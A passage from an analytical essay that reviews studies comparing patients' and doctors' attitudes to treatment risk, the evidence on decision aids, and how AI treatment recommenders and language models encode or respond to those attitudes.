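*Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues, 2001) avoided that problem. It concerned atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Blood thinners such as warfarin prevent many of these strokes but make severe bleeding more likely. The researchers interviewed 61 people in Nova Scotia who were at high risk of atrial fibrillation but did not have it. None had ever taken warfarin, so they had no earlier decision to defend. The researchers also interviewed 63 physicians who treated the condition.

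The interviewers used flip charts with pictures. Without treatment, 12 in 100 patients would have a stroke over two years and 3 would have a severe bleed, typically in the stomach or gut and not fatal. In one scenario, warfarin raised severe bleeds from 3 to 5, and the interviewer varied the number of strokes it prevented. The interviewer alternated between large and small benefits to find the smallest one for which the patient would take the drug or the physician would recommend it. In another scenario, warfarin cut strokes from 12 to 4, and the interviewer varied the number of extra bleeds. Two similar scenarios covered aspirin, which is weaker but causes less bleeding.

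| Threshold per 100 people over two years | Patients | Physicians | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes warfarin must prevent | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with warfarin | 17.4 | 10.3 | 1.1 |
| Fewest strokes aspirin must prevent | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with aspirin | 14.7 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

The gaps in the bleeding rows are large, and the true gaps are probably larger. The interviewers stopped at 22 extra bleeds, when 57% of the patients were still willing to take warfarin. To prevent one stroke in 100 people, the smallest benefit offered, 74% of patients would take warfarin and 38% of physicians would recommend it. Only the aspirin stroke thresholds did not differ reliably between patients and physicians.

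Even so, the typical patient and the typical physician would usually make the same choice. At the rates Devereaux and colleagues took from clinical trials, warfarin prevents eight strokes and causes two extra bleeds, so both would want it. They would disagree if it caused 14 extra bleeds, or if it prevented only two strokes because the patient's stroke risk was already low.

The interviews do not show why the patients accepted more bleeding. They may have thought a stroke was much worse than a stomach bleed, or they may have given extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome. If the second reason is right, they were more cautious than their doctors, and it would be wrong to call them "risk-tolerant" for accepting more bleeding.

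Other research on the same decision suggests that patients want less treatment. *Limitations in Contemporary Pharmacological Stroke Prevention Therapies in Atrial Fibrillation* states that if patients' preferences alone decided, fewer would take blood thinners than guidelines recommend. Devereaux and colleagues mention two studies that calculated the best choice from how patients valued the possible outcomes, and these also implied less demand for warfarin. In one, the result depended on how much patients minded the regular blood tests warfarin requires, and nearly all who did not mind the tests were better off taking it.

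### What doctors choose for themselves and for others

A doctor can answer a survey as if she were the patient, as an adviser, or by guessing what patients want. Devereaux and colleagues asked physicians what they would recommend, while Galizzi and colleagues asked doctors about their own health. These questions can get different answers, because doctors do not always recommend what they would choose for themselves.

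In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) asked American primary care physicians to read about a dangerous illness with two treatments, one of which gave a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant side effects. They randomly assigned each physician either to choose a treatment for themselves or to recommend one to a patient. For colon cancer, 37.8% of those choosing for themselves picked the treatment with the higher death rate, compared with 24.5% of those advising a patient, according to results quoted by Healthcare Economist. For avian flu, the figures from the same source were 62.9% and 48.5%.

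A patient who asks "What would you do?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "What do you recommend?" The physicians put more weight on survival when they gave advice, and in Zhang and colleagues' summary, patients also put more weight on survival than doctors do. Giving advice may thus bring doctors closer to what patients want, or take them too far in that direction. The experiment included no patients, so it cannot show which.

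French general practitioners also say they are less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own. *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'* (Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou, 2018) analysed telephone interviews with 1,568 of them, who rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The average was 5.13 for their own health and 3.31 for their patients', a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Doctors who were more willing to take risks with their own health also tended to be more willing to take them with their patients', so a patient's care may still depend on the doctor's temperament.

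Nebout and colleagues consider four explanations. They think fear of lawsuits is unlikely, because such cases are extremely rare in France. They also reject the idea that doctors exaggerated the contrast to look responsible, because half the sample answered the question about patients first and the order made no difference. The lack of an order effect rules out a deliberate contrast, but a doctor who has heard only the question about patients may still feel that a low number is the respectable answer. The other two explanations are that doctors are paternalistic, or that they know they take more risks than most people and adjust for it. Choosing between these would require knowing what the patients wanted, which the survey did not measure.

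The scale also doesn't define "risk". A doctor might give herself a 7 because she skips her own check-ups and works through a fever, but that score would be of little use in predicting whether she would choose surgery or radiation.

### Whether doctors know what patients want

Doctors whose preferences differ from their patients' can still give suitable advice if they know what the patients want. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy* (2013), Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues asked 131 German physicians to predict the choices of people with HIV, and compared the predictions with the answers 218 patients had given in an earlier study. Of the physicians, 94% rated their knowledge of patients' preferences as good or very good.

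On the whole they were right. In a choice experiment, both groups cared far more about whether a treatment kept the illness from being visible to other people than about any other feature. They ranked the remaining features in nearly the same order. When they rated the importance of 26 features separately, on a scale from 0 to 100, their averages were within 10 points of each other for 18 of the features.

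Some of the largest errors concerned features that protect a patient if her present treatment fails. Patients gave 90 points to avoiding drug resistance and 88 to keeping other treatments available later, but the physicians predicted 60 and 62. The physicians may therefore have underestimated how much patients wanted that protection. In the choice experiment, however, they overestimated how much patients cared about avoiding long-term side effects, so they did not consistently underestimate patients' caution.

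The result is probably close to the best that doctors can do. Mühlbacher and colleagues used the database of a drug company, which also paid for the study, to recruit physicians with many HIV patients. People with HIV are often well informed and have often known their doctors for years. The study tested only whether physicians knew the average. Having each doctor predict the choices of her own patients would be a harder and more useful test. Mühlbacher and colleagues agree that surveying doctors together with their real patients would have been best, but they could not do it.

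We can use the Athens figures to estimate how much knowing the average would help. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a doctor who assumed that every patient switched at the average row would be wrong by about two rows for a typical patient, compared with about 2.6 for a doctor who assumed that every patient shared her own attitude. The remaining error of two rows is as large as the difference between the cautious patient and a risk-neutral one, although part of it is again noise in the answers.

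### How much patients differ from one another

Doctors and patients have about the same attitude to risk, on average, in ordinary gambles over health. In advanced cancer, patients seem more willing than doctors to gamble on long survival. When a benefit comes with extra side effects, patients are more often the group willing to accept them, but doctors are more willing for some diseases and questions. The gap between the groups in these trade-offs ranges from nothing to about one standard deviation.

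Patients often differ from one another by more than that. In a Canadian study included in Zhang and colleagues' review, Gandhi and colleagues asked 153 patients with breast cancer and 40 physicians how much five more years of hormone treatment would have to improve survival to be worthwhile. Four in five physicians answered between 1% and 5%, but only about a quarter of the patients did. About 30% of patients would continue for a gain of less than 1%, which no physician thought enough, while 17% wanted more than 20%.

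An American study by Vaz-Luis and colleagues shows the same pattern for six months of chemotherapy:

| Extra survival | Patients who think it worthwhile | Physicians who think it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 42% | 18% |
| 2 months | 57% | 37% |
| 6 months | 79% | 86% |
| 12 months | 93% | 97% |

Patients look more willing than physicians to accept treatment for a gain of one or two months, and slightly less willing from six months. A researcher who asked only about one month would therefore report that patients accept more toxicity than doctors, while one who asked only about six months might report the opposite, and both would miss that patients' answers vary more. Some of that variation may come from misunderstanding, since a gain of "less than 1%" is hard to picture and some patients may have meant that any gain was worth having. But the lung cancer patients who weighed toxicity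 against survival also varied widely, and they gave similar answers when the researchers repeated the test.

A doctor or a program also could not easily guess how much risk a patient would accept. In that lung cancer study, willingness to accept a more toxic treatment was not significantly related to age, sex, education or how much say a patient wanted in the decision. Devereaux and colleagues also found no link between patients' thresholds and their age, sex, income or education.

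Replacing the average doctor's threshold with the average patient's would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. If continuing hormone treatment improved survival by 5%, more than half of the patients in Gandhi's study would want to continue, but at least 37% would think the gain too small. A recommender that gave them all the same advice would be wrong for a large minority, whether its threshold came from doctors or patients.

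## What happens when patients' preferences shape the advice

Since patients differ so much, the obvious remedy is to find out what each one wants before advising her. Researchers have tested two kinds of tool for this. Decision aids inform patients and help them clarify their values, but usually don't recommend an option. With a decision-analysis tool, a patient rates how good or bad each outcome would be, and the tool combines her ratings with the probability of each outcome to recommend the option with the highest expected utility. Decision-analysis tools are therefore the nearest tested precursor of an AI system that builds a patient's attitude to risk into its advice.

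### What clear information achieves

Most of the evidence on decision aids comes from a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials involved 71 decisions, including ones about heart drugs, cancer screening and joint replacement. They compared decision aids with usual care, which could be general information, a guideline summary or nothing.

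| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's own values | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 | High |
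| Informed choice that matches the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

Aids make patients much better at judging their risks. If 30% of patients judged their risks accurately under usual care, an aid with the average effect would raise that to about 58%. Patients need an accurate idea of their risks before their own attitude to risk can guide them. In Makins's case, if the cautious patient has a 10% probability of the disabling disease but believes it is 5%, she will turn down a drug she would want if she knew the odds.

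Decision aids lengthened consultations by only 1.5 minutes when doctor and patient used them together, and made no reliable difference to the length when the patient used them beforehand. The aids' effects were in the same direction in the 104 newest trials as in the 105 trials from the 2017 edition of the same title (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues).

Decision aids also made patients less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. This counts against Hatherley's fear that bringing values into software will weaken the conversation between doctor and patient, at least for tools that inform without recommending.

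### Whether a choice matches a patient's values

The row of the table most relevant to a recommender covers choices that match people's values. Only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it, and the outcome is hard to measure. One common method tests patients' knowledge and asks whether they feel favourable or unfavourable towards the treatment. A patient's choice counts as informed and consistent with her values if she passes the test and her feelings agree with what she did. Another method asks patients to rate how much they care about particular outcomes and checks whether they chose the option those ratings predict.

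When a trial uses a single score for whether patients are informed and whether their choices match their feelings about the treatment, better knowledge alone can raise the score. Suppose 60% of patients in each group make a matching choice, but 50% pass the knowledge test under usual care and 87.5% pass it with an aid. If passing and matching are unrelated, 30% of the usual-care group and 52.5% of the aid group make an informed, matching choice. The ratio is 1.75, the same as the review's, although the aid has not improved matching. Real trials are unlikely to be this extreme, but some of the measured benefit could come from better knowledge alone.

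The timing of the questions is also a problem. A patient who has just decided to take a drug will probably say she favours it, whatever led her to that decision. Her answers then agree with her choice because she has adjusted them to fit it.

Ratings of outcomes also leave out attitude to risk. The cautious and risk-neutral patients in Makins's case value every outcome identically, so both would rate avoiding the disabling disease as far more important than avoiding side effects. A researcher predicting their choices from these ratings would expect both to take the drug. But at a 10% probability of disease, the risk-neutral patient is right by her own standards to refuse it, and the researcher would record her refusal as a mismatch with her ratings. A better test would ask each patient for the lowest probability of disease at which she would take the drug and compare her answer with her actual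 risk.

Even that test assumes that patients' preferences stay the same. In *Influence of decision aids on patient preferences for anticoagulant therapy* (2007), 98 patients used a decision aid and chose a treatment before learning its name. When they learned the names, 36% changed their choice. Their values probably didn't match both choices, and it is not obvious which one a recommender should try to predict. Some may have known something relevant about the named drug, while others may have reacted to its reputation.

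Other outcomes do not always improve when patients' choices match their values more closely. In *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*, six hospitals introduced decision aids and clinician training for patients with heart failure who were considering an implanted pump. Patients' choices then agreed better with their stated values, but the patients were no surer of their decisions and regretted them no less. The better match may still have been worthwhile, since regret depends partly on luck and on how ill someone becomes.

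### A recommendation from hidden odds

The largest of the decision-analysis trials studied pregnant women who had already had a caesarean. In *Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women*, Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 742 women in England and Scotland to usual care, an information programme or a decision analysis. (This Montgomery has no connection with the court case.) The information programme described the possible results of a planned vaginal birth, a planned caesarean and an emergency caesarean, and gave the odds in numbers and pictures.

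The decision analysis described the same outcomes but didn't show women the probabilities. In *The DiAMOND trial protocol*, Montgomery (2004) explains that each woman rated every outcome from 0 to 1 on a visual scale. The software then multiplied her ratings by the probabilities and gave her a printout naming the option with the highest expected utility.

Both tools reduced decisional conflict, which a questionnaire measures by asking how unsure people are about a choice and why. The information programme lowered it by 6.2 points out of 100, which is within the range of about 5 to 7.5 points that, according to the protocol, can separate people who make a decision from those who delay or remain unsure. The decision analysis lowered it by 4.0 points, which is below that range. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the gap between the two tools is 2.2 points, give or take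 about 2.5, so it could be due to chance. Even with that uncertainty, the women who received a personal recommendation were not much surer of their decision than those who received the odds.

The recommendation may have changed how some women gave birth. In the decision-analysis group, 37% gave birth vaginally, compared with 30% under usual care, while the information programme made little difference. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that decision analysis might substantially affect national caesarean rates, but the result is also compatible with no effect. The figures also count actual rather than planned births, and some women who plan a vaginal birth have an emergency caesarean. A change in the rate would not by itself show that more women had the birth that suited them.

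The study also did not test whether a recommendation helps someone who already knows the odds. The women in the decision-analysis group received a recommendation instead of the odds, but a modern system could easily provide both.

The software also took no account of the women's attitudes to risk. The ratings involved no gambles, so it advised every woman as if she were risk-neutral. A woman who dreaded a rare disaster could express this only by giving it a lower rating, and a rating already near zero can't go much lower. Suppose an option has a 0.5% chance of a disaster that she rates at 0.1, and otherwise leaves her in full health. The risk of disaster lowers the option's value by 0.0045. Rating the disaster at zero would increase that reduction to only 0.005, while keeping the rating at 0.1 and applying the cautious function r(q) = q² would increase it to about 0.009.

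### One patient's decision tree

A trial in north-east England planned to use the standard gamble, which captures some of a patient's caution. *A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment* (Thomson, Eccles and colleagues, 2007) studied people over 60 with atrial fibrillation who were deciding between warfarin and aspirin. In one version of the trial's computer tool, patients valued the possible outcomes through standard gambles. The tool fed these values into a Markov model, which follows a patient through a series of periods. In each period, the patient may stay well, bleed or have a stroke.

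A single two-year period is enough to show how such a calculation works. The odds of strokes and bleeds come from the Canadian interviews described earlier. The values for strokes come from *How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes*, for which Robinson, Thomson and colleagues used standard gambles with patients in the same part of England. On average, these patients valued life after a mild stroke at 0.641 and after a severe one at 0.189. The other two values in the table are hypothetical, as are the assumptions that half of the strokes are severe and that nobody has more than one event.

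| Outcome over two years | Value | Chance without warfarin | Chance with warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, without warfarin | 1.000 | 85% | – |
| Well, but living with warfarin and its blood tests | 0.950 | – | 91% |
| Severe bleed | 0.850 | 3% | 5% |
| Mild stroke | 0.641 | 6% | 2% |
| Severe stroke | 0.189 | 6% | 2% |
| **Expected utility** | | **0.925** | **0.924** |

Going without warfarin scores higher than taking it by less than 0.002. Warfarin prevents eight strokes in 100 patients, but the other patients also have to take the drug, and their small losses add up to slightly more than the benefit. If this patient valued life on warfarin at 0.96 instead of 0.95, the tool would recommend warfarin.

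No interview can measure one person's values that finely. With the reliability found in the Lebanese study, a typical answer might be off by 0.14, about 70 times the amount that would reverse this recommendation. The choice of average also matters. The median value for a severe stroke in Robinson's study was 0, so at least half of the patients thought it no better than death. If the patient in the table agreed with them, warfarin would score higher, at 0.920 to 0.914. Robinson and colleagues advise caution in applying their figures to individual patients, whose values varied widely.

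A sensible tool would report the result in the table as a tie and leave the choice to the patient, which would still mislead her if she is cautious in Buchak's sense. Suppose her risk function is r(q) = q². If we square her gamble answers, as before, and use this risk function instead of expected utility, warfarin has a value of 0.832 and going without it 0.809, so she has a clear reason to take the drug. Applying expected utility to her answers would not reveal that reason, even though the answers came from questions about gambles.

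### Too long and too hard

Thomson and colleagues stopped using this version early in the trial, so they never found out how well it worked. Patients were struggling to understand the standard gamble, and the researchers concluded that the patients' answers were unlikely to reflect what they valued.

Kaner, Heaven and colleagues (2007), in *Medical communication and technology*, analysed videos of 29 of the trial's first 31 consultations. The median consultation took 44 minutes with the standard gamble, 31 minutes with a simpler version of the tool that presented each patient's own risks and benefits without asking for values, and 21 minutes when the doctor gave advice from paper guidelines. The gamble alone typically took roughly 15 minutes, about a third of the consultation, while an ordinary appointment with a British general practitioner lasted about ten minutes. The doctors did not get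 faster with practice.

The extra time did not increase patients' share of the conversation. In the ten minutes before the decision, doctors did 60% of the talking with the guidelines, 65% with the simpler tool and 64% with the gamble. Only 7% of what they said was social or emotional, and this proportion did not differ significantly between the groups. The videos therefore provide no evidence that software makes consultations colder, or that asking for a patient's values makes the doctor listen more. But with only 8 to 11 consultations in each group, the study could have missed small or moderate differences.

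The trial continued with the simpler tool and the guidelines. Patients who used the tool had slightly less decisional conflict straight after the consultation. The difference in treatment was much larger. Among patients not already taking warfarin, 4 of the 16 who used the tool started it, compared with 15 of the 16 who received direct advice.

Thomson and colleagues worried that the tool reduced the use of an effective drug. If the aim is to respect patients' right to choose, the low uptake might be a success. The patients had seen their own odds, and many may have decided that the benefit was not worth the trouble. But the trial did not establish that the 12 who declined warfarin were acting on a settled preference, or that the 15 who accepted it were not.

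Kaner and colleagues also report that a single doctor ran all the consultations in each group. The gap might therefore reflect how persuasive one doctor was, or how much another disliked warfarin, as well as the difference between information and advice. The comparison involved only 32 patients.

A later and better-designed trial did not reproduce the drop. In *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, clinicians at several centres used a tool to discuss warfarin and newer anticoagulants with their patients. The tool improved several aspects of the conversation without significantly changing which treatment patients received or how long the visit took. Earlier trials of such tools in atrial fibrillation had produced inconsistent results. Clear information therefore does not reliably make patients more or less likely to take anticoagulants,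 and a developer cannot judge an aid by whether more people take the drug.

### Conversational AI

A language model could remove some of the problems that made the standard gamble fail in 2003. It could relieve the burden on the consultation by asking patients the questions at home, explaining them again in different words, and checking whether the answers stay the same. But the answers might not be any more meaningful, because patients in Thomson's trial found the gamble confusing even with a trained doctor beside them.

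In *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, a review of possible uses published in April 2026, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues note that relatively few articles deal with decision tools that patients use themselves. They say such systems could draw on questionnaires about patients' preferences and goals, among other material. But their examples of personalised advice are a diabetes system that plans meals and exercise from a patient's blood sugar and habits, and a smartwatch that monitors older people for signs of frailty. Neither involves asking patients how much risk they would accept.

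Dullabh and colleagues also describe a study in which patients considering a knee replacement regarded generative AI as one more source of information, which could help them understand their own risks and decide by their own values, as a decision aid does. The same patients might treat a recommendation differently, because people can mistake a model's confident tone for accuracy and follow advice that is wrong or incomplete. In Thomson's trial, 15 of 16 patients started warfarin on a doctor's direct advice, which suggests that people may readily accept a clear recommendation. If patients accept one from software as readily, the attitude to risk behind it will determine their treatment, whether or not they share that attitude.

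A doctor who checks the advice may not catch the problem. In another study that Dullabh and colleagues cite, primary care physicians reviewed AI-written messages to patients that contained errors. More than half failed to find and correct every error, and 35% to 45% sent faulty messages unedited. A recommendation based on the wrong attitude to risk would be even harder to spot, since every fact in it could be correct.

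### Whether a recommendation adds to the odds

Neither decision-analysis trial showed two groups of patients the same odds and gave only one group recommendations based on each patient's own attitude to risk. Without that comparison, we can't say that tailored recommendations are better than clear information. Current evidence is stronger for clear information, which greatly improves patients' understanding and takes a doctor only a minute or two to provide. In the one trial that tested both, the women who saw the odds became at least as sure of their decision as those who received a recommendation.

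The missing trial would be difficult to run because a patient's attitude to risk changes the advice in only a minority of cases. Suppose a group of patients like those in Makins's case have probabilities of disease spread evenly between 0 and 50%. About 14% of them would fall between the cautious and risk-neutral thresholds. If a third of the patients are cautious and the rest are risk-neutral, taking account of caution would change the advice for fewer than 5% of the whole group. To have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in how many people take the drug, researchers would need around 1,600 patients in each trial group. Montgomery's trial had fewer than half that number across all three groups.

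Recruiting only patients whose odds put them near the threshold would be more efficient. *A Web-Based Tool to Perform a Values Clarification for Stroke Prevention* took a similar approach in a randomised test of an online tool for atrial fibrillation. It asked participants to imagine being a patient whose stroke risk was in the range where guidelines do not clearly recommend for or against an anticoagulant. However, the participants were American adults aged 45 to 64 without the condition, and people with nothing at stake may answer differently from patients who will have to take the drug.

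Patients near the threshold could gain most from a recommendation that reflects their attitude to risk, particularly if they understand the odds but cannot decide, or dislike deciding alone. But errors in measuring that attitude also matter most for them.

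## Whose attitude current AI systems express

The goal that designers set for an older treatment recommender gives some indication of the system's attitude to risk. A general-purpose language model has no such goal for choosing treatments, so researchers have to infer its attitude from the advice it gives.

### What older systems aimed for

*Computer knows best?* describes IBM's Watson for Oncology as ranking cancer treatments by survival. The attitude to risk in such a ranking depends on how survival is measured. Suppose one treatment gives every patient two more years, while another gives 40% of patients ten years and the rest only one. The second has the higher average, at 4.6 years, but the first has the higher median. Ranking by the average is risk-neutral about length of life, whereas ranking by the median puts the safer treatment first, even if the long survivors would live for another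 fifty years.

According to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Watson's recommendations came from what the specialists who trained it said about treating particular kinds of patient, not from its own analysis of the literature. Their judgement may therefore have shaped its advice more than any survival figure did, and its ranking of treatments would reflect their attitude to risk as well as their medical knowledge.

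Cancer teams elsewhere often disagreed with Watson for Oncology. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covers 26 studies, in which agreement ranged from 23% to 96% and was generally lower for older patients and advanced disease. Doctors might well differ over how much risk to accept in such cases, but some hospitals also lacked access to the treatments Watson recommended. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* notes that Watson showed the survival rate and side effects of any treatment a doctor selected. A doctor could therefore have reconsidered the ranking for a cautious patient.

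The "AI Clinician", which researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018, had a narrower goal. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes it as a proof of concept for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the largest reward. Its reward depended on whether the patient survived. It recommended less intravenous fluid and more drugs that raise blood pressure than doctors gave. Patients whose doses were closest to its advice had the best survival, according to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*. That does not prove the advice was better, because doctors may use the most unusual doses for patients who are already dying.

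A reward for survival makes attitude to risk irrelevant, though it looks risk-neutral. If death counts as 0 and survival as 1, the value of a treatment under Buchak's rule is r(chance of survival). Since r rises with that chance, cautious and bold patients would both choose the treatment with the highest chance of survival. Their attitudes make a difference only when some survivors end up better off than others.

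For example, suppose treatment A saves 80% of patients but leaves all the survivors with a disability, a state they value at 0.7. Treatment B saves 78%, of whom two-thirds recover fully and a third survive in a state they value at 0.3. A system with a survival reward chooses A. A risk-neutral patient prefers B, by 0.598 to 0.56, while the cautious patient with r(q) = q² prefers A, by 0.448 to 0.372. The system's choice matches the cautious patient's only by accident. If three more patients in every 100 survived treatment B and recovered fully, the system would switch to B, but the cautious patient would still prefer A.

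Technical details of the reward can also introduce an attitude to risk. Survival is known only at the end of a hospital stay, so it gives a program little guidance about each step along the way. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, which describes another sepsis system, therefore scores each step by the log odds of death in hospital, with lower being better.

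A patient might have a 10% chance of dying on one drug and, on another, either a 1% or a 19% chance, each equally likely. Her overall chance of dying is 10% either way. But the log odds of dying are −2.2 for the first drug and average −3.0 for the second, so a score based on log odds favours the second. When the chance of dying is above 50%, it favours the more predictable drug instead. The developers adopted the measure on clinicians' advice as a practical substitute for survival, and nothing suggests they meant it to express a view about risk.

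### Acknowledging a preference and acting on it

A user can change a language model's apparent goal with a single sentence. In the growth-hormone case from Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 weighed the risks and benefits differently when told to speak as the boy's doctor, as an insurance company or as his parents. The boy himself was not one of the roles. The example doesn't show whose side the model would take if a patient asked for advice without assigning it a role.

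In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, the physician Sanjay Basu examined both the default and the effect of a stated preference. He took two cases from notes on patients insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had 13 versions, one with no stated preference and 12 with a sentence from the patient about risk, quality of life, cost or another concern. Basu gave every version once to each of four models, for a total of 104 trials.

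The models recommended a course of action and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5. They also reported whether they had acknowledged the patient's values and whether those values had influenced the recommendation. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations as more aggressive in the heart case (4.0) than in the cancer case (3.0).

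In every readable answer to a version that stated the patient's values, the model reported that it had acknowledged them. But the preferences moved the scores by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. In 12 of the 48 combinations of model and preference, the score did not change. Six of these involved preferences, such as wanting a simple plan, that need not make treatment more or less aggressive. The other six are harder to explain. For example, Claude's score stayed the same for a patient who strongly preferred to avoid drugs, although its written recommendation may have changed in ways the score did not capture.

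Basu describes these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which appears to be a mistake. The largest possible shift is four points, so shifts of 0.5 to 1.1 points are 13% to 27% of the maximum. Dividing by four twice gives the smaller percentages.

Statements about risk had the largest effect. One hypothetical patient was "willing to take higher risks for a chance at better outcomes", and another preferred "the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller". Adding the published shifts to each model's default gives these average scores:

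| Model | No stated preference | Willing to take risks | Prefers the safest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The four models started up to 1.5 points apart, but they all ended at 4.0 for the patient who was willing to take risks. This is more encouraging than the overall averages. The models differed most when the patient said nothing about her preferences, and a plain sentence about risk removed much of the difference. The choice of model therefore matters more for a patient who doesn't think to mention her attitude to risk.

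It is also unclear how far the scores should have moved. In Makins's case, a model would be right to acknowledge a patient's caution and still give the same advice at a 2% probability of disease, but Basu's measures would count it as unresponsive. Testing whether a model acts on a preference requires cases in which that preference should change the decision. Neither of these cases included the odds needed to work out whether it should.

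Another problem with the scale is that Basu expected a patient who wanted safety to get less aggressive treatment. For someone with chest discomfort, though, the safest option might be more tests or a night in hospital. All four models' average scores were lower for the patient who wanted safety. That may have been justified in these two cases, but a model that always treated "safe" as "do less" would give the wrong advice to a patient who feared an untreated disease.

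Basu calls the results exploratory. Each default is the average of two answers. The models rated their own recommendations, and no doctor checked that a 2 from one model meant the same as a 2 from another. Basu also ran DeepSeek-R1 on a Mac workstation, so it was probably a much smaller version of the model.

### The same answer every time

In a larger experiment, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared models with doctors on 50 clinical dilemmas, a set called VALUEPRISM. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different ethical principles. In one, a doctor must choose whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. A language model drafted 110 cases, and physicians reviewed them and rejected 60. The researchers put every remaining case to 12 models ten times each, and 25 American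 physicians answered each case once.

When given the same case repeatedly, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The physicians were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models were no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians most.

The comparison does not show that models are more rigid than individual doctors, because nobody asked the physicians to answer the same case ten times, and each might also have given the same answer every time. But a model gives its answer to many more patients than one doctor does. If 55% of doctors recommend one treatment and 45% the other, patients who see different doctors get different advice, while patients who consult the same model nearly all get the same advice. Variety among doctors gives a patient a chance of hearing the other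 view if she seeks a second opinion, though the advice she gets still depends on which doctor she happens to see and may not suit her.

As in Basu's experiment, the models discussed considerations that did not decide the outcome. On average, their explanations covered 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally. Chandak and colleagues also tested whether three of the models responded to changes in the case. Rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers reran the original text. Reversing the meaning of those sentences changed 23%. The models therefore reacted to more than the wording, although most of their decisions stayed the same after the reversal.

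#### How the priorities are inferred

VALUEPRISM estimates how much weight a decision-maker gives to four principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Each option scores +1 on a principle it promotes, −1 on one it violates and 0 otherwise. The difference between two options' scores shows what choosing one over the other gains and loses on each principle. A statistical model then finds the four weights that best predict the decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases.

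Suppose the involuntary hold comes out one point ahead on beneficence and nonmaleficence and one point behind on autonomy and justice. The log odds of choosing it are then

w(beneficence) + w(nonmaleficence) − w(autonomy) − w(justice)

where w stands for the weight on each principle. With hypothetical weights of 1.0, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.2, the result is −0.2, which corresponds to a 45% chance of choosing the hold. The researchers finally convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

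Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but only 6% to 13% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro. Those four models were further from the group's priorities than 95% of individual physicians. The other eight were within the physicians' range. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, so when a hospital chooses a model, it is something like choosing one opinionated doctor to advise everybody.

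The exact shares depend heavily on how people score the options. When other physicians rescored the options, the full order of the four principles stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians was more stable.

These shares don't measure risk attitudes. A doctor who withholds the drug in Makins's case at a 10% probability of disease might be risk-neutral, or she might be especially reluctant to cause side effects. VALUEPRISM could record both as concern about harm. It also presents each dilemma with one fixed set of facts, but identifying a risk attitude requires seeing how choices change with the odds. To measure a model's attitude, researchers could give it Makins's case with probabilities of disease from 1% to 40% and note where its advice switches from withholding to treating. A switch near 7% would match the cautious patient,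 and a switch near 27% would match the risk-inclined patient. The researchers would still have to state how good or bad each outcome is for the patient, or they could mistake the model's assumptions about side effects for caution.

### More tests than doctors order

Models' treatment plans give some indirect evidence about the attitude to risk they express. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study that Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. They gave notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits to 24 AI systems, asked each for a care plan, and priced the plans at Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' plans.

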